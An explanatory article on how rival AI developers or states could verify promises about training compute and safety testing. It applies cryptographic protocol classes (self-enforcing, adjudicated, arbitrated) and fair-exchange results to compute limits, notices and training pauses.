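# Verifying AI compute and safety-testing commitments: self-enforcing, adjudicated and arbitrated protocols

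## Promises about computing power and safety tests, and what checking them involves

Verifying AI commitments means checking whether a developer or a state has kept a promise about how it builds and releases AI systems. Most proposals concern two sorts of promise. One is to train no model with more than a set amount of computing power, or to give notice before doing so. The other is to put each new model through safety tests and hold back its release if the results are bad. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the party whose conduct is in question the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security.

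An expert with access to a developer's model, data and code could work out what the developer had done, but these files are an AI company's core property, and no rival will get to read them. Most of the technical methods therefore try to establish only whether a promise was kept, while the files stay secret. Some cryptographic protocols let the other party detect cheating immediately, some leave evidence for a later judge, and some need a trusted intermediary throughout. Promises about AI do not all suit the same type of protocol.

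### Training compute

A current AI model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model does well on its training data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

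Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, mostly descendants of graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of operations in parallel. They connect thousands of chips into a cluster, and the chips exchange intermediate results over fast links throughout training. Clusters are large, expensive and use a lot of power, which explains much of the interest in verifying compute. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and take up almost no space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, also notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

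There are two standard ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice. The second starts from the model. For many large language models C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, about two to compute the model's prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weights.

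Deciding which compute to count takes more judgment than the multiplication. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments that only teach the staff something, and the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. These choices are defensible, but a developer could use a lot of compute on excluded work and still report a modest total in good faith. Any limit on compute needs a similar list of what counts and what doesn't.

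### Safety tests

A safety evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. The tasks might measure how much the model helps someone who wants to build a biological weapon, or how well it breaks into computer networks. In adversarial evaluations, testers try to provoke the harmful behaviour that the developer has trained the model to avoid.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see three main difficulties when one country wants to evaluate another's model. The testers have to get the right model, the process has to be secure for both sides, and the tests have to measure what they are supposed to measure. Verification can help with the first two but can do very little about the third, because a badly designed test can be run honestly and still fail to measure what it should. Baker and colleagues likewise ask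 how to check a technical rule, but leave open whether a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" reduces the danger that prompted it.

### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026. Providers may legally cross this threshold, but they then take on duties listed in the Commission's *General FAQ*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

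The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because runs this large take months to plan, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins.

The provider makes the estimate itself and may use any method, so long as the result is accurate to within 30% in its "best judgement". It reports the figure to two significant digits and describes how it was calculated. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

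The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, some of them about independent external evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

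The Office can test a model itself, so its checks on safety go well beyond self-reporting. Testing a finished model shows what it can do but gives only a rough idea of how many operations went into it, so for compute the Office still depends mainly on the provider's records and can fine the provider if they are misleading. That may be enough inside one legal system, but two rival states have no common authority that could fine either of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

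### Two developers, A and B

Suppose that two rival developers, A and B, make each other the same two promises:

1. Neither will carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP without giving the other notice.
2. Before releasing a model, each will run an agreed test suite on its final weights, and will release the model only if the score is below an agreed line. A higher score means a more dangerous model.

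Each is the prover for its own conduct and the verifier for the other's. Neither will show the other its weights.

Suppose A owns 25,000 chips, each with an effective speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion operations per second. The cluster performs 25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 FLOP per second, so it reaches A and B's threshold of 10^26 FLOP after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. It passes the EU's threshold, which is a tenth as high, in less than 12 days. With twice the chips, A would reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. By the second formula, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model of one trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens.

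A dishonest A would lie about the utilisation U. B might learn the number of chips from an inspection and the duration from the power the site draws, but U is much harder to see from outside. If A ran its chips for the full 116 days at 40% of peak and reported 30%, its declared total would be 7.4 × 10^25, comfortably under the limit. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve as an open research problem.

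### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues start from declarations, in which each party reports which large clusters it owns and what it used them for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then has to establish four claims, which they call subgoals.

1. The declared work ran as claimed. A declares that its cluster spent the spring training a certain model, with certain data and code. If the model is a decoy that A trained cheaply while the chips did something else, the declaration is false.
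2. The declared work has the required properties. A declaration can be perfectly true and still reveal a breach: a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP without notice, say, or the release of a model that scored above the line.
3. The known data centres are fully accounted for. If A's declared run took 70 of the 116 days, B will want to know what the chips did in the other 46, which is time enough for another 4 × 10^25 FLOP.
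4. No hidden data centres exist. Perfect records for one cluster are worth little if A has a second one that B has never heard of. A large number of chips scattered over many small sites would serve A just as well.

If all four claims hold, no large violation can have taken place. But the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest part. If B would detect a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, a rational cheat builds the hidden cluster, and B's chance of catching it is about 20%.

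Small breaches can also add up. A might get 6 × 10^25 FLOP from the unexplained hours in its known cluster and another 5 × 10^25 from a hidden one, then combine them in a single run above the limit. The proposed remedy is a buffer. B could set the alarm for each claim at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the overall limit, so that the 6 × 10^25 from the known cluster would trigger it.

The framework covers the use of thousands of chips over several months. A's first promise fits that scope closely, but the second fits less well because running a test suite or publishing a file of weights takes little compute.

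### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and even a small change to the file produces an unrelated string. Under SHA-256, a standard hash function, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If A gives B the hash of its final weights in March, A cannot substitute the weights of a safer model in an April test without being detected, because whoever runs the test can hash the weights and compare. A hash handed over early for this purpose is called a sealed record. It hides long, unpredictable data well, but short data can be guessed. If A sealed a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, B could hash all 101 numbers and look for the match, so A has to add a long random number to the score before hashing.

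With a Merkle tree, A can seal many files under one hash and later open just one of them. Suppose A has eight checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A hashes each one, then combines and hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root, which A gives to B. To prove later that checkpoint 3 was in the set, A supplies that checkpoint and three other hashes: those of checkpoint 4, of the pair 1 and 2, and of the group 5 to 8. B uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the one A gave earlier. With a million checkpoints, A would need to supply only twenty hashes along with the checkpoint.

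Digital signatures show who issued a message. The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33 and keep the remainder. To sign the number 4, A computes 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves 16. Anyone can check the signature with the public key by computing 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4, the original number. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the private one. A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the message. The message may still be false, or the signer may have stolen a copy of the key. Scher and Thiergart regard key theft as the main security issue for chips that sign reports of their own location.

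A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a friend who cannot tell red from green doubts that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. Repeated correct answers therefore convince the friend that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is red. In principle, A could similarly prove to B that the weights behind a given hash score below the line, without revealing anything else about them.

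A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip, which chip makers sell as Confidential Computing. A enters its weights, B enters its test questions, and a program that both have read in advance outputs one number, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of these environments.

Network taps attach to the cables between chips and copy or hash the traffic. Suppose A declares that a thousand of its chips only answer customers' questions, in groups of eight. Groups doing that work exchange little data with one another, whereas chips training a model together constantly exchange corrections to the weights. Heavy, regular bursts of traffic between the groups would therefore be evidence against A's declaration. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of using such evidence to prove that a cluster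 ran the declared job and nothing else.

The most direct way to check a declared run is to repeat part of the computation, which is called re-execution. If A saved a thousand checkpoints at even intervals, B could ask for checkpoint 500, repeat the work up to checkpoint 501 and compare the results. That part of the run took A's cluster 2.8 hours, and a cluster of 250 similar chips would need about twelve days to repeat it. Both sides must trust the machines used for the repeat, because B could otherwise steal the checkpoint.

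Even then, the two results may not match exactly when A is honest. Chips round every result to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum matters. If a chip keeps three digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right, each small number is lost in rounding and the answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the answer is 1.01. A graphics chip splits a long sum into many pieces that it processes in parallel, and the order in which it combines them can vary with the timing, the chip model, the software version and the number of chips. Two honest runs can therefore differ in the last digits. Since changing one digit changes a hash completely, comparing hashes could then make an honest A look like a cheat. B can accept results that are merely close, which may let a dishonest A make small changes undetected, or the two can agree on software that fixes the order of every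 sum, which usually slows the computation.

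## The three classes: when cheating can be proved, and to whom

Suppose someone repeats part of A's training run and gets a different result. If B does this while the run is still going, B may be able to stop it. If the run ended months ago, B needs evidence that would convince somebody else. If A will only show the checkpoint to a neutral laboratory, the laboratory makes the comparison, so B never sees the mismatch and has to take the laboratory's word for it.

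Cryptographers have names for these three situations, which are easiest to learn through an example. *Self-Enforcing Protocols*, a 2009 essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, describes three ways for two people to divide a piece of cake in half. They can ask someone impartial to cut it. One of them can cut it, and the other can complain to a parent or a judge if the halves look unequal. Or one can cut and the other can choose. If the cutter makes one piece bigger, the other person can take it, so nobody has to supervise the cutting or hear complaints.

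### Definitions

A protocol is a series of steps, agreed in advance, that two or more parties follow to complete a task. The literature on protocols dates back to at least 1983, when the magazine *Computer* published DeMillo and Merritt's *Protocols for Data Security*. Schneier's *Protocol Building Blocks*, a chapter of his textbook *Applied Cryptography*, sets out the three classes.

An arbitrated protocol needs a trusted outsider every time it is used. Suppose Alice is selling a car to Bob, a stranger who wants to pay by cheque. She won't hand over the title (the ownership document) until the cheque clears, and he won't hand over the cheque until he gets the title. So Alice gives the title to a lawyer, Bob gives Alice the cheque, and Alice deposits it. If the cheque clears, the lawyer gives Bob the title. If it bounces, Alice shows the lawyer proof and gets the title back. The lawyer has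 no stake in the outcome and collects the same fee either way.

Arbitrators cost money, cause delay, and are an obvious target for corruption because everyone depends on them. Newman (2000), in the university lecture notes *Computer and Network Security*, adds secrecy as a drawback, but counts the arbitrator's complete knowledge as an advantage and describes arbitrated protocols as often much easier. Secrecy is probably the biggest concern for A and B, since an arbitrator who knows everything knows the model weights.

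Adjudicated protocols were designed to reduce spending on arbitrators. The parties run the ordinary part themselves and bring in a judge only if there is a dispute. For example, Alice and Bob can negotiate and sign a contract without a judge, and most contracts never reach one. The ordinary part leaves evidence that lets the judge tell later whether someone cheated and, in a well-designed protocol, who it was. Adjudicated protocols rely on the fear of being caught to deter cheating, but they don't prevent it.

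Schneier's textbook sets two conditions for a self-enforcing protocol. The other party must detect cheating immediately, so that the protocol stops, and the cheater must not get what he wanted. A remote coin toss meets both. Suppose A and B must decide whose model is tested first, and each would rather go second. A picks 0 or 1, attaches a long random number, and sends B a hash of the two. B announces 0 or 1. A then reveals its digit and the random number, and B checks them against the hash. If the two parties' digits match, B goes first, and otherwise A does. The hash prevents B from seeing A's digit early and A from changing it later. A could still refuse to reveal a losing digit, so they agree beforehand that A goes first if it refuses.

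This protects only the toss. A can still lose it and then refuse to be tested. Schneier concedes a similar weakness in his essay's cake-cutting example, since one person can always punch the other and run off with the whole cake. According to the textbook, some situations have no self-enforcing protocol, and mathematicians have proved that none can exist for certain tasks.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo took over the scheme in 1997 for contracts that software carries out. Szabo, in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, a later version of that article, calls the arbitrated class "mediated", to match business usage, and draws each class as a diagram. With A and B in place of his Alice and Bob, the diagrams are:

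- self-enforcing: A ↔ B
- mediated: A ↔ intermediary ↔ B
- adjudicated: (A ↔ B) → evidence → adjudicator

In the mediated diagram, everything passes through the intermediary, while in the adjudicated one, A and B deal with each other directly and the adjudicator receives only the evidence they leave behind. However good the adjudicator is, an adjudicated protocol is impossible unless A and B leave evidence that an outsider can interpret.

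### Three questions

The three classes are defined by who can tell that cheating occurred, when they can tell, and whose honesty the conclusion depends on.

| Class | Who can tell? | When? | Whose honesty does it depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enforcing | The other party | During the run, before the cheat gains anything | No outsider's |
| Adjudicated | A third party, from the evidence | Afterwards, if someone complains | The adjudicator's, but only in a dispute |
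| Arbitrated | The arbitrator, who tells the others | Usually during the run | The arbitrator's, every time |

Designers most often get the last column wrong. Newman, in notes for students, recommends asking of every protocol who trusts whom, and for what, and then looking for hidden assumptions. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, recommends replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a trick he credits to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. The reassuring "B trusts the inspector" becomes "B is vulnerable to the inspector", which describes the same arrangement but makes the reader want to know more about the inspector.

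### A and B's promises

None of these writers had AI in mind, and sorting A and B's promises into their classes is analysis rather than an established result.

The promise about compute (no training run above 10^26 FLOP without notice) has a simple arbitrated version. An inspector whom both sides accept works inside A's data centre, reads the logs, watches the machines and tells B once a month whether A is still under the limit. B learns nothing about A's model. But B can't check the report, so if A bribes the inspector, A can break the promise without B finding out.

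For an adjudicated version, A could make a Merkle tree of each week's checkpoints and logs, sign the root and send it to B every Monday. B keeps the roots but can't read anything from them. If A later releases a surprisingly good model and B becomes suspicious, the two go to a panel they agreed on in advance, and A has to open the records. If the logs add up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and A gave no notice, A's own signed records prove the breach. If A falsified the logs to get a smaller total, the panel can repeat part of the run and look for a mismatch. The agreement also has to treat a refusal to open the records as a breach, or A would refuse. The panel sees A's secrets only if there is a dispute, which Szabo describes as a common outcome of this kind of design. These records would not cover a hidden second cluster.

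A self-enforcing version is much harder to find. Schneier's essay gives the example of voting by a show of hands, which is self-enforcing because everyone in the room can count, but which gives up the secret ballot. Giving up secrecy here would mean A sending B all its data and weights during training so that B could follow the whole run, and A won't agree to that. It would also meet only one of the two conditions, because B could see A pass 10^26 FLOP but couldn't stop it, and A would still have its model. To meet the other condition, something has to make the extra training fail.

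When A must give B notice, B can tell whether it arrived. But if A says it sent the notice and B denies receiving it, a judge can't tell who is lying. A can protect itself by publishing the signed, dated notice where anyone can see it.

Parts of the promise about safety tests fall into different classes. If a neutral laboratory runs the test suite on A's weights, B depends on the laboratory for the score each time, so that part is arbitrated. The laboratory can include the hash of the weights it tested in its signed report. If A later publishes different weights for download, the mismatch is evidence that a judge could use. If A only lets customers send questions to the model over the internet, B never gets a file to hash, so that evidence doesn't exist.

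Suppose A skips the tests and releases its model by posting the weights online. B may notice within minutes, but by then thousands of people may have copied the file, and A has got what it wanted. So even such quick detection doesn't make the protocol self-enforcing.

### Four things the classes are not

Economists use "self-enforcing agreement" in a different sense, which international relations scholars also apply to treaties. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, defines one as an agreement that lasts only as long as each side thinks it is better off continuing than ending it. No third party rules on violations, and the only remedy for a side that discovers one is to end the agreement. Each side therefore weighs what it would gain by breaking the agreement against the future benefits it would lose. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* traces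 the mathematics to work on repeated games in the late 1950s.

As an invented example, suppose the agreement is worth 10 units a year to A, and A values each future year at 90% of the one before. If B catches a violation and ends the agreement from next year, A loses 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. In general the loss is bd/(1 − d), where b is the yearly benefit and d is the weight A gives to next year relative to this one. If a violation would gain A 50, A keeps its promise so long as B is certain to catch the violation. If B would catch only half of all violations, the expected loss drops to 45, and A does better by cheating.

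This calculation leaves open how B catches violations. If B relies on an inspector, the agreement is self-enforcing in the economists' sense, but the protocol underneath is arbitrated. The two senses are related, because Schneier's essay also explains self-enforcing protocols by incentives. One of its examples is a Greek tax on antiquities, under which the owner stated an object's value and the government could either tax it at that value or buy it for that price. The incentive in such protocols comes from the transaction itself, whereas Telser's agreement depends on future dealings that both sides value. An owner who understates the value may lose the object immediately, and cut-and-choose works even between strangers who will never meet again.

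A distinction from contract theory, the economics of what people can usefully write into contracts, fits the classes much better. Szabo notes that economists want a contract to be observable by the parties and verifiable by third parties such as auditors and judges. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* treats failures of observability and verifiability as separate problems. Sometimes one party can't see what the other does, and sometimes nobody can describe and verify the facts to a court.

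Suppose B has a spy in A's laboratory who reports that A has passed the limit. B is now sure of the breach, but it can't show anyone how it knows without exposing the spy, and a judge might not believe the spy anyway. Economists would call this breach observable but not verifiable. A self-enforcing protocol needs breaches to be observable in time for B to respond, while an adjudicated protocol needs them to be verifiable. In writing about AI agreements, however, the "verifier" is the other party, so a verifier may establish something that an economist would call unverifiable.

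Verification, which establishes that A broke its promise, is also separate from enforcement, which makes A stop or penalizes it. The EU's AI Office can do some of both, since it can test a model and fine the provider. If a powerful government backs A, a panel that rules against A may only be able to publish its ruling. Szabo distinguishes proactive protections, which make a breach impossible or let the victim walk away with little loss, from reactive ones, which deter a breach or recover damages. He thinks loss of reputation may often be the only practical penalty in cross-border online trade, and concludes that a reactive system needs very good evidence to work. The name "self-enforcing" obscures the difference between verification and enforcement because such a protocol does both in one step. In adjudicated and arbitrated protocols, somebody has to act on the finding.

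The last source of confusion is the phrase "third-party audit", which is common in AI policy. Such an audit is usually an arbitrated protocol, because the auditor examines every model or comes in every year, whether or not anyone has complained, and everyone else relies on the auditor's conclusion. It can be mistaken for an adjudicated protocol because a third party examines evidence in both. A quick test is whether the third party would still have work if nobody ever disputed anything. If so, the protocol is arbitrated. An expert who comes in only after a complaint, and works from records that A signed months earlier, is an adjudicator, even if their job title is "auditor".

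Auditors don't always meet the textbook's standard for an arbitrator either. The lawyer in the car sale gets paid whether or not the cheque clears, but an auditor whom A hires and can replace next year with a more agreeable one has a reason to care about the result. Szabo worried instead that accounting firms were collecting large amounts of inside information from the companies they audited, and that paper-era methods offered few effective controls on the auditors. A laboratory that tests the models of both A and B would be in much the same position.

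### A live check with signed answers

Some protocols seem to belong to two classes. Suppose B has a way to construct questions that A can answer correctly only if the declared training run is in progress, and sends A one every hour during the run. B catches a wrong answer within the hour. If A also has to sign every answer, B can keep the wrong one and show it to a judge a year later.

The definitions allow this. B can detect a wrong answer as the protocol runs, and the judge can detect it later from the evidence left behind. Newman's notes define a self-enforcing protocol more strictly, as one in which either party can "determine and prove" cheating as the protocol proceeds. Only the signed version could meet that definition. Schneier's definition requires detection but not proof. It seems the better one to use, because it would be odd to exclude cut-and-choose, which proves nothing to anybody.

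If A signs only the answer, B could present A's correct answer to the ten o'clock question to the judge as A's answer to the eleven o'clock one. So A has to sign the question and answer together, and each question should contain a random number that B never uses again, a standard way of tying messages to a particular exchange. The judge must also be able to work out, without relying on B, that the answer is wrong.

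A can also cheat by not answering. B notices at once, but the judge has no signed message and can't tell whether A ignored the question or B never sent it. So the same protocol can leave good evidence of one kind of cheating and none of another, and it makes more sense to classify each kind of cheating separately than to give the whole protocol one label.

In a self-enforcing protocol, the cheater must also gain nothing. If a wrong answer only alerts B, A can still finish the training run. The live check is self-enforcing only if a wrong answer stops the training or makes its result useless, and B needs some control over A's chips to do either.

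### A chip with somebody else's keys

Suppose every chip in A's cluster counts its operations and shuts down when a run reaches 10^26 FLOP, unless A has given notice. If A tries to cheat, the cluster stops. No inspector or judge takes part, and a diagram of the protocol would show only A and B.

But the counter is software, and the chip accepts any new software that carries the chip maker's signature. The maker can sign a version that doesn't count, perhaps for money or because A's government orders it to, or someone might steal the signing key. A's chips would then run past the limit while B still believed that they couldn't. Because B is vulnerable to the maker, the arrangement has an unacknowledged arbitrator. Szabo gives a smaller example, a car lock with a back door that lets the bank take control if the buyer stops paying. A second buyer who doesn't know about the back door might think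 that only someone with the car keys can control the lock.

The textbook's standard requires both sides to accept the arbitrator as disinterested. The chip maker is a poor arbitrator by that standard because it sells chips to A.

The chip still helps B, because A can no longer cheat alone. A has to bring in the chip's maker or steal from it, and a conspiracy is harder to arrange than a private decision to cheat. Szabo's 2001 essay discusses a similar case, a card that proves to outsiders which program it is running. Szabo observes that users must still trust the card's manufacturer, but that the manufacturer is at least separate from whoever operates the machine.

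Taken strictly, this argument would mean that no protocol is self-enforcing. Szabo says that no protocol is entirely free of such assumptions, and even in the coin toss A and B both rely on the hash function and on their own computers. We can reasonably call a protocol self-enforcing if neither party has to trust an outside person or organisation. B can have its own mathematicians study the hash function and can buy a different computer, but it has no comparable way to check or replace a chip maker that holds the only signing key for A's whole cluster.

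The obvious remedy is to take the signing key away from the maker. Chaum (1982), in *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, argued that organisations which don't trust one another can build and run a computer system that all of them trust, if they can agree on a workable design. Encryption protects the data that the system stores and sends, so only a small part, which he called a vault, needs physical protection. A and B could design the counter together and split the signing key, so that the chips accept new software only if both approve it. The maker could then no longer sign an update that switches off the limit for A, but B could also block a harmless repair. Somebody would still have to manufacture the chips to the agreed design, and the vault would have to withstand attack by A, which owns the building where it is kept.

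## Why some promises cannot be made self-enforcing

A and B could remove the chip maker from the protocol by splitting the signing key, but some promises, such as a mutual pause in training, cannot be made self-enforcing by any redesign of this kind.

Suppose A and B agree to something stricter than giving notice. For a year from 1 January, neither will carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP. They have identical clusters, each of which can reach that total in about 28 hours.

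### Who signs first?

Developers A and B each want the other's signature on the pause agreement before the pause begins. If A signs first, B can keep A's signed copy, continue training and decide later whether to sign.

Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. Micali's *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* describes a version in which each party has a string of text that the other wants and would recognise. An exchange is fair if either both get what they want or neither does. But the strings travel over a network and one has to arrive first, so a dishonest party who receives the other's string first can stop without sending their own.

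Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that no sequence of messages between two parties alone can guarantee a fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner sketch the proof in *Fair Exchange*. Suppose A and B have a fair protocol for exchanging items. It has to end, so one of B's messages must be the first to give A enough information to reconstruct B's item. B doesn't trust A, so B will send that message only if it already has enough of A's item. B could therefore stop just before sending it and leave A without B's item, so the protocol isn't fair.

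The proof assumes that an item is worth having only when complete, that nobody can take it back after delivery, and that the parties have no intermediary whom both trust. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) found that fair exchange is impossible even in a synchronous model, where delays have a known limit, unless there is some process that everyone can trust in advance. The difficulty is therefore not just that A can't tell whether B has quit or its message is late.

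Flipping a coin looks easier, because neither side hands over anything valuable. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that it has a similar weakness. Suppose two parties exchange messages for r rounds, after which their results agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then one of them can cheat in a way that shifts the other's result away from 50–50 by at least

ε/(4r + 1)

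If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2, and the guaranteed bias is 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and about 0.012 percentage points for a thousand. More rounds shrink this lower bound but never bring it to zero.

Each party needs a fallback result in case the other goes silent. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so if each is fair they match only half the time. By the end they have to match more often, so some message must make a match more likely. A cheat can work out its own fallback just before sending such a message, then either send it or quit, depending on which result it prefers.

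The earlier toss to decide whether A's or B's model is tested first avoids the practical harm because both are known to prefer going second. If A quits, A goes first, so quitting can only hurt A. Cleve would still count this as bias, since A can force a result it doesn't want. When nobody knows which result a cheater would prefer, A and B can't choose a default that punishes quitting.

### Small steps, or a third party on call

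The parties can partly remedy this unfairness by exchanging their obligations piece by piece, so that neither gets far ahead. Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues describe such protocols in *A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts*. In one variant that Pagnia and colleagues describe, the parties hold each other's encrypted signatures and reveal the keys one bit at a time. Suppose A quits when it still lacks 60 bits of B's key and B lacks 61 bits of A's. Each can still find the missing bits by trying every combination, but B has twice as many to try.

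That is tolerable if their computers are about equally fast. But if A's are a thousand times faster, A might finish the search in a day while B needs about five and a half years. The method is therefore a poor fit for two developers who won't tell each other how much computing power they have. It also gives neither developer a way to tell whether the other will bother to finish.

*A fair protocol for signing contracts*, an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Or and colleagues, adds a judge so that its protocol works even when the parties' computing powers are very different. Honest parties never need to call the judge. Cryptographers describe exchanges with a third party used only when needed as "optimistic", and Pagnia and colleagues trace them to a 1997 paper by Asokan, Schunter and Waidner. In a later protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, the parties need outside help only if one of them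 cheats or crashes, and either can force a timely and fair end without the other's cooperation.

Micali's protocol for certified email shows how this works, and it applies to A's problem of proving that B received the promised notice. A encrypts the notice so that only a trusted "post office" can open it, and sends it to B. B signs the encrypted message and returns it as a receipt. A then sends the readable notice. B encrypts this notice with the post office's public key and checks that the result matches the message B signed.

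If A takes the receipt and sends nothing more, B brings the encrypted message and its own signature to the post office. The post office opens the message for B and sends A the receipt. Otherwise B could bypass A and get the notice without acknowledging it. If both developers follow the protocol, the post office never learns that they exchanged anything. B can still refuse to sign at the start. Then A has no receipt and B has no notice, so A may still need to publish the notice.

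Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, proved that in any fair, timely protocol of this kind, a player who optimistically leaves the third party out gives the opponent an advantage. Pagnia and colleagues describe how a job applicant could exploit such an advantage. While still able to complete or abandon the contract, the applicant shows the employer's signature to a rival employer and asks for more money. A could likewise take B's signature on the pause to a third developer and ask for better terms.

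The post office can complete the exchange because it can supply what A withheld. In other cases a third party can cancel something already delivered, as when a credit-card company reverses a payment. Without either power, according to Pagnia and colleagues, the parties can achieve only "weak" fairness, in which an honest party can prove its good conduct to an outside judge. Weak fairness is close to an adjudicated protocol, and it is the better model for a pause in training, because no third party can pause on A's behalf or cancel what A gained by training.

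### Gains that survive detection

Suppose that on 1 March, two months into the pause, A secretly begins a 116-day training run. B discovers it on 26 May, day 87. By then, A's cluster has done 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, three quarters of the planned total, and A has the resulting weights.

B has caught A during the run, but A has been benefiting from the violation since March and has already gained a lot. In cut-and-choose, by contrast, the second person notices that the pieces are unequal before anyone has eaten any cake.

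B can insist that A delete the weights but cannot make sure that A hasn't kept a copy. Pagnia and colleagues describe the same difficulty in getting digital goods back from a customer. If the pause collapses, A needs only 29 more days to finish, whereas B has to start from nothing. Since extra compute usually brings diminishing returns, the unfinished model may already provide more than three quarters of the finished model's benefit.

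To satisfy Schneier's full definition, the protocol would have to prevent or cancel this gain. B might control an input that A's training needs, such as a weekly licence for A's chips. If B notices the run after three days and the current licence has seven days left, A gets ten days of training. That is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the planned run but well above the pause's limit. The licence would have made little difference to the run that B discovered on day 87, because B would have kept renewing it until then.

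A deposit could offset the gain instead. If the secret run is worth $5 billion to A even after discovery, and B has a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit must exceed $10 billion for A to lose money on average by cheating. But someone has to hold the money and decide whether A cheated, so the protocol again needs an outsider. To avoid that, A and B could both pay into an account that opens only with both signatures, but each could then refuse to release the other's deposit unless given a share of it.

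The size of the deposit is also hard to set in advance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a penalty has to exceed what an aggressive government would think it could gain by breaking its word. Otherwise, such a government could feign restraint until it had the decisive capability and then break its word. They also note that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after massive AI-driven growth. A deposit from A has the same weakness if A expects the forbidden model to make it far richer. The money also doesn't fully compensate B unless B values it as much as the pause it lost.

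B could also try to match A's progress. If both train openly from 27 May, A finishes on 24 June and B on 19 September. With twice the chips, B would finish on 23 July, 29 days after A. B could catch up immediately if A handed over its unfinished weights, but this would require cooperation from a developer that has just broken its promise.

Even if B does catch up, both parties now have a model that the pause was meant to prevent. A has lost its lead but keeps its model, so equal progress makes the protocol self-enforcing only if a lead was all A wanted. If A wanted the model for its own sake, it has still gained by cheating.

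### Conduct outside the protocol

In another essay, *The Value of Self-Enforcing Protocols*, Schneier imagines pirates who put their bags of gold in a safe during a storm. The safe breaks and the gold gets mixed together. Each pirate then announces how much he had. If the claims add up to the total, everyone gets what he claimed. Otherwise, the captain keeps it all. A pirate acting alone gains nothing by exaggerating, but Schneier admits that the captain could conspire with one of them to make the claims add up wrong. The rule also can't detect gold that a pirate hid elsewhere before the storm.

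A might train the model on a hidden cluster instead of its declared one, pay an ally to train it, or buy one from a developer outside the pause. B would have no false message to catch, because A could do any of these without sending B a message.

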